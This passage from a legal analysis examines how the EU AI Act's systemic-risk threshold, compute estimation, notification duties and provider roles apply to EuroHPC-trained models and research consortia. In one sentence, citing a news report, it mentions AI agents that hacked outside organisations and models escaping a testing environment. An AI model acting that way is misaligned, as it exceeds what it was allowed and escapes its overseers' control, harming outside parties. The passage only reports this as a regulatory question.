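Sharing weights only among the partners during training is part of development, so Article 2(8) exempts it. The Blue Guide similarly excludes transfers for testing from placing on the market when the product is still being manufactured. After training, the partners can continue to study the model together, and if they built it only for research, Article 2(6) applies as well. The case for exemption weakens when a partner starts to use the model to run a service or make decisions about people. Giving the finished weights to a partner firm for its own products may count as a first supply to a downstream company.

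Under a gated research licence, the consortium approves each applicant and allows only scientific use. This brings the release closer to direct use by a research collaborator, which Wernick and Meding think Article 2(6) covers. They also suggest that researchers could stress the scientific purpose of a release, but warn that this may not be enough for general-purpose models. If it isn't, the licence leaves the consortium worse off when its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, because a research-only licence disqualifies it from the open-source exemption. Above the threshold, the exemption doesn't apply anyway, so the restriction has no disadvantage under the Act and might help. The winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge cannot use such a licence because its model must be open-source.

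If the consortium keeps the weights but lets anyone use the model through a chatbot on a website, a claim that the model's sole purpose is research would be hard to sustain, because a chatbot is on the Commission's list and members of the public will use it for whatever they like. The argument that the service is non-commercial is also weaker than for a download, because a chatbot falls under recital 97's rule on a provider's own systems, which has no commercial condition. A closed study with recruited participants would have a better claim to be research. The public chatbot is also subject to duties as an AI system, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

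## When a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, and who must notify

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a figure that a team can work out before there is a model to test. A provider that expects to cross this threshold must notify the Commission, usually before the main training run, and may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk.

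A few EuroHPC projects could reach 10^25 FLOP. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 runs at 50% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million GPU hours. JUPITER's 24,000 chips are of the same generation, so the whole machine could do the work in about ten days. The table applies the same assumptions to allocations that a team might win and use on JUPITER.

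| Allocation | GPU hours | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| Large Scale, lower limit | 50,000 | 9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Extreme Scale, lower limit | 400,000 | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Extreme Scale, upper limit | 12 million | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2.5% of JUPITER for a year | 5.3 million | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last row covers only the JUPITER part of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge prize, which also includes other machines. Adding 2.5% of Leonardo brings the year's total to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, assuming each chip runs at 300 trillion operations per second, the Commission's figure for an older Nvidia chip of the same type. The real total would be lower because no team keeps its chips busy all year, but the winner has to plan with the threshold in mind.

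### The threshold and the power to change it

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), without a full legislative revision of the AI Act. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It had not done so by late 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the text that includes this summer's amendments, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

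Governments and experts have pressed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted one to reduce the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Bertuzzi later reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10^25, and the Commission had still not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

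Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended a threshold of 10^26. They thought that 10^25 would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted to catch only the ten to twenty most advanced models. They also argued that a regulator who wanted to catch a fixed level of capability would have to keep lowering the threshold, because algorithms improve and the same compute produces a more capable model each year.

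If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a team would need all of JUPITER for more than three months to reach it, and none of the allocations in the table would come close. Models that are near the threshold today would be far below it.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the number of business users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model, even though its training took only about 10^24 FLOP. For a consortium's language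 model, wide use by European companies seems a more likely ground for designation. The heavier duties would start when the Commission informed the provider, which could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

### Two ways to estimate the compute

Providers may use any method of estimation. The Commission describes two in the annex to its guidelines. The first counts hardware:

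**C = N·L·H·U**

Here C is the training compute, N the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each GPU in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the GPUs achieve. If the number of GPUs changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

A supercomputer's ranking speed is the wrong value for H. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, but rankings measure speed on 64-bit numbers. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, which the chips process much faster. A team that used JUPITER's ranking speed of about 10^18 operations per second would conclude that the whole machine needs almost four months to reach the threshold, instead of ten days.

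The second method starts from the design of the model:

**C ≈ 6·P·D**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter for the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and about four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

This formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, the minimum size in the Grand Challenge, would cross the threshold after 4.2 trillion tokens. That is far fewer than the 36 trillion used to train two of the Commission's reference models, each with fewer than two billion parameters. EUROPA's planned model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Putting all trillion parameters into the formula would greatly overstate its compute, so the consortium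 would have to count the operations in each pass and multiply by the number of passes.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes, in its best judgement, that it is accurate to within 30%. The provider must also document its method and assumptions. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to get, especially before training. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 must still notify, because the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would go further and require both methods, since a large gap between the two results suggests an error or a false declaration.

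### What goes into the total

Cumulative compute includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model) if the data are not public. The provider must also count the compute for samples it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count.

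A team that merges or averages several models, or starts training from existing weights, must add the compute used to produce those weights to its own. Suppose a consortium takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although the consortium itself used only about 1.7 million GPU hours. If the original developer never published its figure, the consortium will have to estimate it.

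The Commission leaves out:

- synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something, and failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a "parent" model from which the new model learns, a technique called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers
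- repeated calculations that save memory.

If a partner's large model writes private training texts for the consortium's model, the compute used to write the texts counts toward the threshold, but the compute used to train the large model does not. If the partner publishes the texts, the compute used to write them does not count either. The Commission excludes it because a provider may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. This favours open research projects, which often publish their datasets anyway. The guidelines do not specify when the data must become public, so a consortium that released a dataset just to get under the threshold would be taking a risk.

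### A total that no partner sees

Suppose three partners train a dense model with 70 billion parameters. A university pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens, a research institute post-trains it, and a company generates synthetic data that it keeps private.

| Partner | Work | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| University | Pre-training (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Research institute | Post-training | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
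| Company | Private synthetic data | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |

Each partner's own figure is well below the threshold, and even the university and the company together reach only 9.3 × 10^24. The model crosses 10^25 only when all three figures are added. The company's figure is the most likely to be left out, because its work happened on other machines and changed no parameters.

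The total is also very close to the threshold. If the company had overestimated its share by a tenth, the true sum would be almost exactly 10^25, and the presumption applies only above that figure. A consortium in this position would still be wise to notify, because an unnecessary notification means some extra paperwork, while a provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

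Under Article 52(1), the two-week period starts when "it becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold, but the article does not specify who has to know. The Act does not oblige consortium partners to tell the provider how much compute they have used. Yet the Commission expects the provider to estimate compute before the main run and then to monitor actual and expected use throughout the model's life. A provider cannot do this unless its partners report their use to it.

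A coordinator that the Commission treats as the provider may be in a particularly weak position, since an office that only manages the grant may never see a record of a training job. The Commission lets firms that modify someone else's model use a fixed figure if they cannot find out how much compute went into it. It makes no such allowance for a provider whose own partners did not report their compute, so not knowing the total would probably be a poor defence.

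The partners can solve most of this by requiring, in their consortium agreement, that each of them report its planned compute before pre-training starts and again when the plan changes. Each report should include the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train any weights the partner intends to reuse. The project's total should also include compute that a separate firm contributes. The hosting centre's job records can help to check the figures, but when a project trains on several supercomputers, as OpenEuroLLM does, each centre's records cover only part of its compute.

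### When the two weeks begin

The two weeks are an outer limit, because the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the current text, requires notification "without delay". They start when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. In a planned training run, this is known before the model crosses. *Recital 112, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy* explains that developers allocate compute up front and so can know before training is complete whether a model will cross the threshold.

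Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their cumulative compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins while the run is still being planned. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total and notify if they become reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

Erben and colleagues thought that developers would typically be sure one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, though they had only limited public information about how companies plan. A EuroHPC team could know much earlier, because it has to apply for a specific number of hours, and an Extreme Scale application spends about six months in peer review. The two weeks could plausibly start on the date the JU grants the hours, since that is when the team gets its compute.

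An award of computing time does not always mean that a model will cross the threshold. Some hours go to failed jobs or to experiments that do not count, and chips on a shared machine may run well below half their peak speed. A team with a six-month allocation may cross the threshold only if it wins a second one. The second award is then the better starting point, unless the team already had good reason to expect it.

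The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe the method used, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send it through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, although it may withhold confidential information.

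Under Recital 112, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open-source, such as EUROPA's, because safety measures may be harder to put in place after release.

### Who notifies before anyone has released the model

The duty to notify falls on the provider, but at the planning stage nobody has yet placed anything on the market.

On a strict reading, nobody has to notify before release. Article 3(63) supports this reading because it excludes pre-release research models. A consortium could conclude that the two weeks start on release day. The words about a threshold that "will be met" would still have a use, because a provider might keep training a model after releasing it.

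The Commission does not accept this reading. In its guidelines, it expected everyone who was training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, "with a view to placing the model on the market", to notify within two weeks. Recital 112 supports the Commission because its stated aim is to let the AI Office anticipate releases, and the strict reading would defeat that aim. A consortium that relied on the strict reading would have to persuade a court that the Commission was wrong.

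Whether the Act applies before release is also a practical question in the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The outcome could help clarify when a provider's duties begin.

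If an intention to release is enough, the member that plans to publish the model should notify. If the partners have not agreed who that is, the coordinator is the natural choice. It could name the other partners in the notification and explain that they have not decided who will release the model. Nothing in Article 52 prevents this.

A consortium might train a model purely for research, pass 10^25 FLOP, and only then decide to publish it. Since it wasn't planning a release while it trained the model, it seems sensible to start the two weeks for notification on the date of that decision. A consortium that notifies and then drops the release should tell the AI Office, which encourages informal contact with developers during training. An email at the planning stage would be an easy way to resolve most of these doubts.

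### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks even though it meets the threshold. The provider must submit its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not regard this as a fixed level. A model that would have been among the best in 2023 may therefore fall well short in 2026.

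The provider of a publicly trained model that just passes 10^25 in late 2026 may have a good case against the presumption of systemic risk. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If it had kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would now use about sixty times as much compute as in 2023. Better algorithms make a 10^25 model trained in 2026 more capable than one trained in 2023, but the leading companies have better algorithms too. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, which helps a provider whose model exceeds it by 3%.

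The consortium would have to make this case before it had a model to test. The Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores, for example from a scaling analysis, in which developers train smaller versions of a model and extrapolate from their results. It also advises providers to describe the architecture, model size, training data and expected use of tools. Academic groups should be good at producing this kind of evidence.

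A team that wins a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and publicly promises Europe a model to rival the best, will find it awkward to assure the AI Office that its model will not be among the most advanced. Both statements can be true if the model is only the best of its kind, such as the best open model for all 24 official EU languages. But the Commission would consider both, and the case would be harder if the model matched the leading companies' models in some languages and trailed them in others.

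A provider may also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that Article 51 requires both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. On that view, a very capable model with little reach and little potential for harm should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist, but it does not take into account safeguards that the provider has built or plans to build. In its view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still carries systemic risk, and its provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk.

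Submitting arguments does not suspend any duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The provider has a right to see its file and to be heard before a rejection. A consortium should therefore budget for the full set of duties even if it expects the Commission to accept its arguments.

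The provider must notify again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, for example because the consortium wins another allocation and continues training the model. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and it can still designate the model later if, say, many companies start to use it.

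## The supercomputing centre and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking

A hosting centre and the EuroHPC JU do not become providers by supplying computing time, so neither has to notify the Commission when a project on its machine is about to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Either could become a provider through a model of its own, since several centres already train models and the JU could in principle order one from a contractor.

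### What a hosting centre controls

Each hosting centre signs a contract with the JU that sets out the centre's duties. Under EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement*, a template for mid-range machines, the centre runs the supercomputer on the JU's behalf. It must keep the machine working and secure, apply the access rules set by the JU's governing board, and give all users the same quality of service. It must also record the use of computing time in a form the JU can audit. The template defines access time as time in which users execute "their programmes", and it frees the centre from liability if users misuse the machine.

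The centre and the JU draft the users' terms together, and centres add their own rules. CINECA, which operates Leonardo, signed an access policy in May 2024 under which it issues the accounts, monitors the system and may prohibit any application it reasonably considers a security threat. It may also withdraw access from users who break the rules. NAISS (2026), Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, reserves the right to log all use of its services.

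These powers let a centre stop a training run, but not choose the model's design or data or decide when the model is finished. NAISS expects academic users to make their results public unless a contract provides otherwise, but the team still decides what to release and under what name.

The centres also disclaim responsibility for what users store. CINECA's users work at their own risk and own their data. Access to NAISS does not transfer "custody or administrative responsibility" for users' content to NAISS or its legal host, Linköping University. Under terms like these, the weights of a partly trained model are the users' content.

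### Terms that mention the AI Act

CINECA's list of unacceptable purposes includes "Any usage not allowed by the EU AI act". The *Usage Policies* of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich, make users of its AI systems responsible for complying with all the Act's requirements. NAISS has only a general rule that users must obey the law.

CINECA's ban works best against practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring, and is poorly suited to enforcing a model provider's duties. The Act does not forbid anyone to train a large model, and a provider would breach many of its duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, only when it releases the model. By then the team may no longer have an account. Notification is the main exception, because the two-week deadline can pass during training. CINECA might then argue that the team was using Leonardo unlawfully,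 although the Act does not make notification a condition for continuing to train.

These terms are also accepted by individual users rather than by the organisations that become providers. CINECA defines a user as an individual with permission to use its machines, and that individual is liable for damage caused by breaking the policy, except in cases of simple negligence. A coordinator that never logs in has not accepted the terms, so a centre that wants a commitment from the provider itself needs a contract with the organisation.

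LRZ's rule is broader, but it cannot change who the provider is. If LRZ developed and published a model, it could not pass the provider's duties to its users, and a user who developed and published one would have those duties even without the rule. Such terms mainly help a centre show that it treated the model as somebody else's project.

The JU and the centres could make better use of their terms by asking every large training project to name its intended provider before it gets access. The hosting template requires user terms to be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and asking all projects above a certain size should meet that condition. The partners would also have to decide before the main run, when the duty to notify may begin, who will release the model.

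### Why supplying compute is not enough

Domyn, the company that leads EUROPA, has already released a smaller model trained on a EuroHPC machine. According to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), Domyn Edge came out on 20 October, has four billion parameters and was trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula for dense models gives a training compute of about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about a thirtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Domyn is the provider because it developed the model and released it under its own name, and CINECA's role in running Leonardo does not change that.

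The model could not be trained without the centre's machine, and the centre can end the project by closing the accounts. This is the best argument for treating a centre as a developer, but the electricity company is also indispensable and could end the project by cutting the power. To meet its duties, a provider must also know things that a centre does not, such as where the training data came from, how the team tested the model and what it did about copyright. A centre could find out only by inspecting its users' files, which its staff normally look at for security and maintenance.

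The Commission's example of the online repository supports the same conclusion, because a supercomputing centre is even less involved in a model's release than the company that hosts the download.

Under the hosting template, the centre operates a computer "on behalf of" the JU, but the users' programmes are their own. The JU is therefore not in the position of a client whose contractor develops a model for it, although the Commission uses the same phrase for that case.

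Technical support is a harder case. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes the help that AI Factories give small firms as free and "customised", and staff who rewrite part of a team's training code have contributed to the model in the ordinary sense. A sensible test is whether the staff make the team's design run faster or help decide the design. Choosing the data mixture, or judging whether the model is good enough to publish, is development. Even if its staff do this work, the centre should not become a provider unless the release also carries its name.

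### Centres that make models

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) runs MareNostrum 5, and its language technology group trains models on it. The group has published the Salamandra models and the 40-billion-parameter ALIA-40b on Hugging Face under BSC's name and an open-source licence. BSC therefore meets two parts of the Act's definition of a provider, because it develops the models and releases them under its own name. Whether it has also placed them on the market depends on whether the releases are commercial. ALIA would be hard to present as an isolated scientific publication, because the Spanish government promotes it as public infrastructure for companies and administrations.

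ALIA-40b is very probably far below the systemic-risk tier, since a dense model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Because it is open source, it should also be exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The government's support raises the question of whether BSC developed the model for itself or for a ministry. If a ministry had ordered the model and released it under its own name, the ministry would be the provider. BSC published it, so BSC is the likely provider.

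Other centres work on models as members of a consortium. Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre that runs JUPITER, was a member of OpenGPT-X, which two Fraunhofer institutes led and the German economy ministry funded. The same two institutes are now Domyn's partners in EUROPA. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* announced OpenGPT-X's Teuken-7B, a model for all 24 official EU languages. BSC, CINECA and the Finnish centre CSC, which operate three of the leading EuroHPC machines, belong to OpenEuroLLM, as does the Dutch centre SURF.

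A centre in this position can rely on its terms of use as host, but they do not protect it as a member that has promised its partners to help build the model. The coordinator would usually be the provider, but a centre that did substantial work on the model and put its name on the release would be a provider under the literal wording of Article 3(3). To avoid that, it should ask the partners to credit it in the documentation and leave its name off the model.

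The hosting template also requires the centre to notify the JU without delay of any situation in which economic or other interests could compromise its impartiality. This conflict-of-interest rule may well apply to a centre that schedules jobs for hundreds of projects, one of which is its own model.

For these questions, the relevant actor is the legal person, which may be much larger than the computing centre. NAISS is legally part of Linköping University. If linguists at Linköping published a model under the university's name, the university would be the provider even if nobody at NAISS knew about the project.

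Centres also offer chatbots and programming interfaces. Jülich's Blablador, for example, lets researchers use open models on the centre's own computers. A centre that runs somebody else's model, even under a new name, does not become the model's provider, but it may be the provider of the chatbot, which is an AI system with separate duties. A centre that runs a model it trained itself is the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and offering the service commercially counts as placing the model on the market.

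A centre could become the provider of somebody else's model in two situations. The first is when it significantly modifies the model, for example through very extensive further training. The second is when the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution. If a company or institution in the EU nevertheless builds such a model into a system and places the system on the EU market, the European Commission treats it as the model's provider under its guidelines. A centre should therefore read the licence before it adds a large foreign model to its chatbot, especially if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

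### Whether the JU could have a model developed

The EuroHPC JU can in principle be a provider, because the definition covers agencies and "other bodies". Its listed activities do not include making models, although it gained new tasks on AI gigafactories and quantum technology this year. To become a provider, it would have to do something new, most likely commission a model.

EU budget law distinguishes between procurement, grants and prizes. In procurement, the public body specifies what it wants, pays a contractor and receives the result. A grant supports the recipient's own project, and in the EU's research programmes the recipients normally own what they produce. A prize rewards the winner of a contest.

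Suppose the JU published a tender for a model in all 24 official EU languages, paid a university to train it and released the weights as the "EuroHPC model". The university would be a contractor, and the JU would be the provider if the release was commercial. If the JU instead gave the university a grant, and the university released the model under its own name, the university would be the provider, even if the money, the machine and the technical result were identical.

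The label on the contract does not decide who the provider is. A "grant" that let the JU approve the design, take the weights and publish them in its own name would look like an order for a model. If the JU instead bought a model for internal study and left the contractor to release it, the contractor would more likely be the provider of the public version. Selling computing time does not make the JU a customer for models. Under the hosting template, fees from commercial use of the EU's share go into the JU's budget, which puts it in much the same position as a cloud company.

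### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, is closer to ordering a model than ordinary EuroHPC access is. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026), the challenge's main rules required, as well as the minimum size and compliance with the AI Act, a modular design, open weights and architecture, and a private company under EU control as leader. DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also lists a commitment to give the community broad access to the result. The European Commission expected the challenge to "deliver open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses.

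A customer might write a specification like this, but a comparison with an order shows that other features of the challenge fit a prize much better.

| | The JU orders a model | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The JU specifies it | The Commission set minimum requirements, and applicants proposed the rest |
| Public contribution | Payment for the work | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year, and support |
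| Release | The JU publishes the model | The consortium has to make it open |
| Name | The JU's | The consortium's project name |
| Likely provider | The JU | Domyn, as coordinator |

The consortium has considerable freedom over the design. 葉 reports a plan for about 500 billion parameters, while Simpson's later technical account describes about a trillion. Both sizes satisfy the rules, and the consortium decides which to build. The project also serves the winner's own interests. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, calls the expertise and infrastructure that the company will gain "even more important" than the model (Domyn, 2026). His remarks describe a company building up its own business, although a contractor can also learn from a job.

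The requirement to publish the weights does not make the prize an order for a model, because research funders often require open publication without becoming the publishers of the work. The condition on complying with the AI Act is weaker evidence against an order, since a customer would also want its contractor to obey the law.

An earlier contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, resembled an order even less. According to AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, it was open only to single small or medium-sized companies, not to consortia or universities. It offered prizes of €250,000 and two million GPU hours per project on LUMI. According to CORDIS, the EU's research news service, the winners had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A customer who had ordered a model would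 be unlikely to accept published findings instead. A licence limited to non-commercial use also does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

The public announcements of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge do not specify who owns the model or the name EUROPA. Those terms belong in the Guide for Applicants and the agreement with the winner. A clause giving the Commission or the JU ownership of the weights would strengthen the case for treating that body as a customer, although ownership is not part of the definition of a provider. A public body's right to release the model under its own name would matter more.

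If any public body were the customer, the Commission would be a better candidate than the JU. The Commission announced that it had chosen EUROPA, while the EuroHPC JU described its role as granting access to the machines. But if the Commission were the customer, it would be the provider of a model that only it can regulate, which is a good reason to keep the award a prize rather than a purchase.

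### The Commission's two roles

Even with Domyn as the provider, the Commission has an interest in the model it will supervise, because it votes on the JU's governing board and it selected EUROPA. The AI Office is also part of DG CONNECT, the department that deals with EuroHPC policy.

The conflict could arise in practice if Domyn tried to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. To accept Domyn's argument, the Commission would have to find that the winner of its own frontier competition was not at the frontier, after it had announced a model "designed to perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities". If it rejected the argument, it would impose the heavier duties on a project it wants finished on time. Either choice would create a political difficulty that the Commission would not face with an American or Chinese model.

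One can reply that the Commission has long given research grants to companies while enforcing competition law against them. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice. The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risky model regardless of who funded it, and companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider.

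These safeguards work better against harsh treatment than against lenient treatment. Domyn would have good reason to challenge a fine in court, but it would not appeal against a decision to leave it alone, and the Act does not clearly oblige the Commission to act on a complaint. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently and impartially, but the Act has no matching article for the Commission. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does require EU institutions to handle people's affairs impartially. The Commission could do more to show that it meets this standard by keeping staff who work on EuroHPC away from such cases and by publishing its reasons when it exempts a model it helped fund.

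The Commission has known since June that the winner plans a very large model, but Domyn would still have to notify it if the model was going to cross the threshold. The AI Office would ordinarily ask the provider for a project's job records, and it cannot assume that it may obtain them through the JU. Under the hosting template, the JU and the centre may use documents marked as confidential only for the purposes of their agreements, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing or the law requires disclosure.

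### When an EU body is the provider

If the JU released its own model, it would have the same duties as any other provider, but it is less certain which authority would enforce them. The JU is an EU body, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees how EU institutions use personal data, also has powers over those institutions under the AI Act. WilmerHale's *Supervision and Enforcement of the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes the EDPS as the Act's enforcer towards the EU institutions.

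Two provisions of the Act seem to give different authorities jurisdiction over the case. Article 70(9) makes the EDPS the competent authority for EU bodies that "fall within the scope" of the Act, without distinguishing between systems and models. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, without exempting models from EU bodies.

The Commission has a better claim than the EDPS to enforce the rules for general-purpose models against the JU. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, an online copy of part of the Act, reproduces a definition in which the EDPS takes the place of national authorities for "AI systems" that EU bodies put into service or use. National authorities have no power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so the EDPS should have none either when it stands in for them. The EDPS also describes its role in terms of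 EU bodies' AI systems. The argument for the EDPS is that it is more independent of the JU, because the Commission has a seat on the JU's board and the EDPS does not.

The choice would affect the size of a fine. The EDPS can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches, according to DATUREX's *Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*. For an ordinary breach by the JU, the Commission's ceiling for model providers, at least €15 million, would be at least twenty times as high. DATUREX says the limits for EU bodies are lower because taxpayers fund them, a reason that applies equally to models and systems. But the rule on EDPS fines, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*, refers to the purpose of the "AI system" concerned and does not mention models.

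A Commission fine on the JU would be a strange penalty, because the EU budget pays much of the JU's costs and would also receive the fine. An order to correct or withdraw the model would have more effect, although the Commission votes on the JU's board. If the Commission were the provider, the Act does not set out how it would request documents from itself or punish its own failures.

A chatbot built on the JU's own model would complicate matters further, because the AI Office and the EDPS could both have powers over it. This summer's amendments gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to a European Parliament summary, while the EDPS has powers over AI systems that EU bodies put into service. In a joint opinion in January, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to prevent an overlap by defining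 the boundary in the binding articles (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions in the final law for areas such as law enforcement, border management and the courts, but none for EU bodies. The JU would be wise to agree with the AI Office and the EDPS on which of them supervises such a service before opening it to the public.

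## The research consortium and its coordinator

Since neither the hosting centre nor the JU normally becomes the provider, the provider's duties fall on one of the parties that trained the model. For a publicly funded project, the Commission usually considers the coordinator first. EU grant rules make the coordinator responsible for reports and payments, but that role gives it no control over the training run or the release.

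### Two contracts and no legal person

Members of an EU research consortium, whom the EU calls beneficiaries, normally sign a grant agreement with the funder and a consortium agreement among themselves. The consortium agreement covers votes, money and intellectual property. Neither contract creates a legal person. Many projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, base their consortium agreement on a template called DESCA. Under DESCA, the members do not form a partnership or joint venture, and the coordinator may not make binding declarations for the others unless the agreement provides for it.

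Because of these clauses, the project name on a download page usually refers to a group that cannot own the weights or pay a fine, although the clauses do not bind the Commission.

Under the standard Horizon Europe grant agreement, results belong to the members that produce them, not to the funder. If several members produce a result together and their contributions can't be separated, they own it jointly. Model weights will often be jointly owned, because one member's data and another's training code have shaped the same numbers. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, but the contract binds the members either way. OpenEuroLLM's grant comes from a different programme, Digital Europe, whose standard terms also leave results with the members that produce them.

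The default rules on joint property suit patents better than open models. A joint owner may license the result to outsiders without the others' permission, but it must give them 45 days' notice and fair compensation, and the licensee may not grant sub-licences. The Apache 2.0 licence, a common choice for open models, allows sub-licences, and a free release brings in no money to compensate the other owners. Partners who want to publish a jointly owned model therefore need a written agreement first. A member that plans to publish any result must also give the others 15 days' notice, and they can object if publication would significantly harm their legitimate interests. The coordinator has a say in the release if it owns part of the model or if the consortium agreement gives it one.

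### What a coordinator does

The coordinator monitors the project, passes messages between the members and the funder, checks and submits the members' reports, and distributes the grant money. It may not hand these tasks to another member. It has no general power to tell the others how to do their work. All members are jointly responsible for the technical side, so if one fails to do its part, the others must find someone who will. The AI Act has no equivalent, since it places all the duties on the provider.

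| | Coordinator of an EU grant | Provider under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Collects reports on progress and costs | Must know how the team trained and tested the model, and on what data |
| Typical deadline | 60 days after a reporting period, which often lasts 18 months | Two weeks, to notify a model that will cross 10^25 FLOP |
| Release | Decides only as a part-owner or under the consortium agreement | Places the model on the market under its own name |
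| After the project | Submits a final report and keeps records, normally for five years after the last payment | Keeps its duties while the model is on the market |

A team can plan, start and finish a large pre-training run within one reporting period, so a coordinator that relied on the ordinary grant reports could learn about the run more than a year after it should have notified the Commission. A report to the project's grant officer does not count as a notification, even if the officer works for the Commission, because the AI Office has its own channel for notifications.

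The members can also replace the coordinator by amending the grant agreement. The Act sets out no procedure for transferring a provider's duties for a general-purpose model to another provider, so a coordinator that was the provider when the model was released would probably remain responsible for it after being replaced.

### Three open model projects

OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM train on EuroHPC machines. Apertus is a useful comparison because it was developed in Switzerland and trained on a Swiss public supercomputer. None of the three projects' models has passed 10^25 FLOP. The table's compute figures come from applying the Commission's formula for dense models to the published parameter and text token counts. They leave out fine-tuning and, for Apertus, images and audio.

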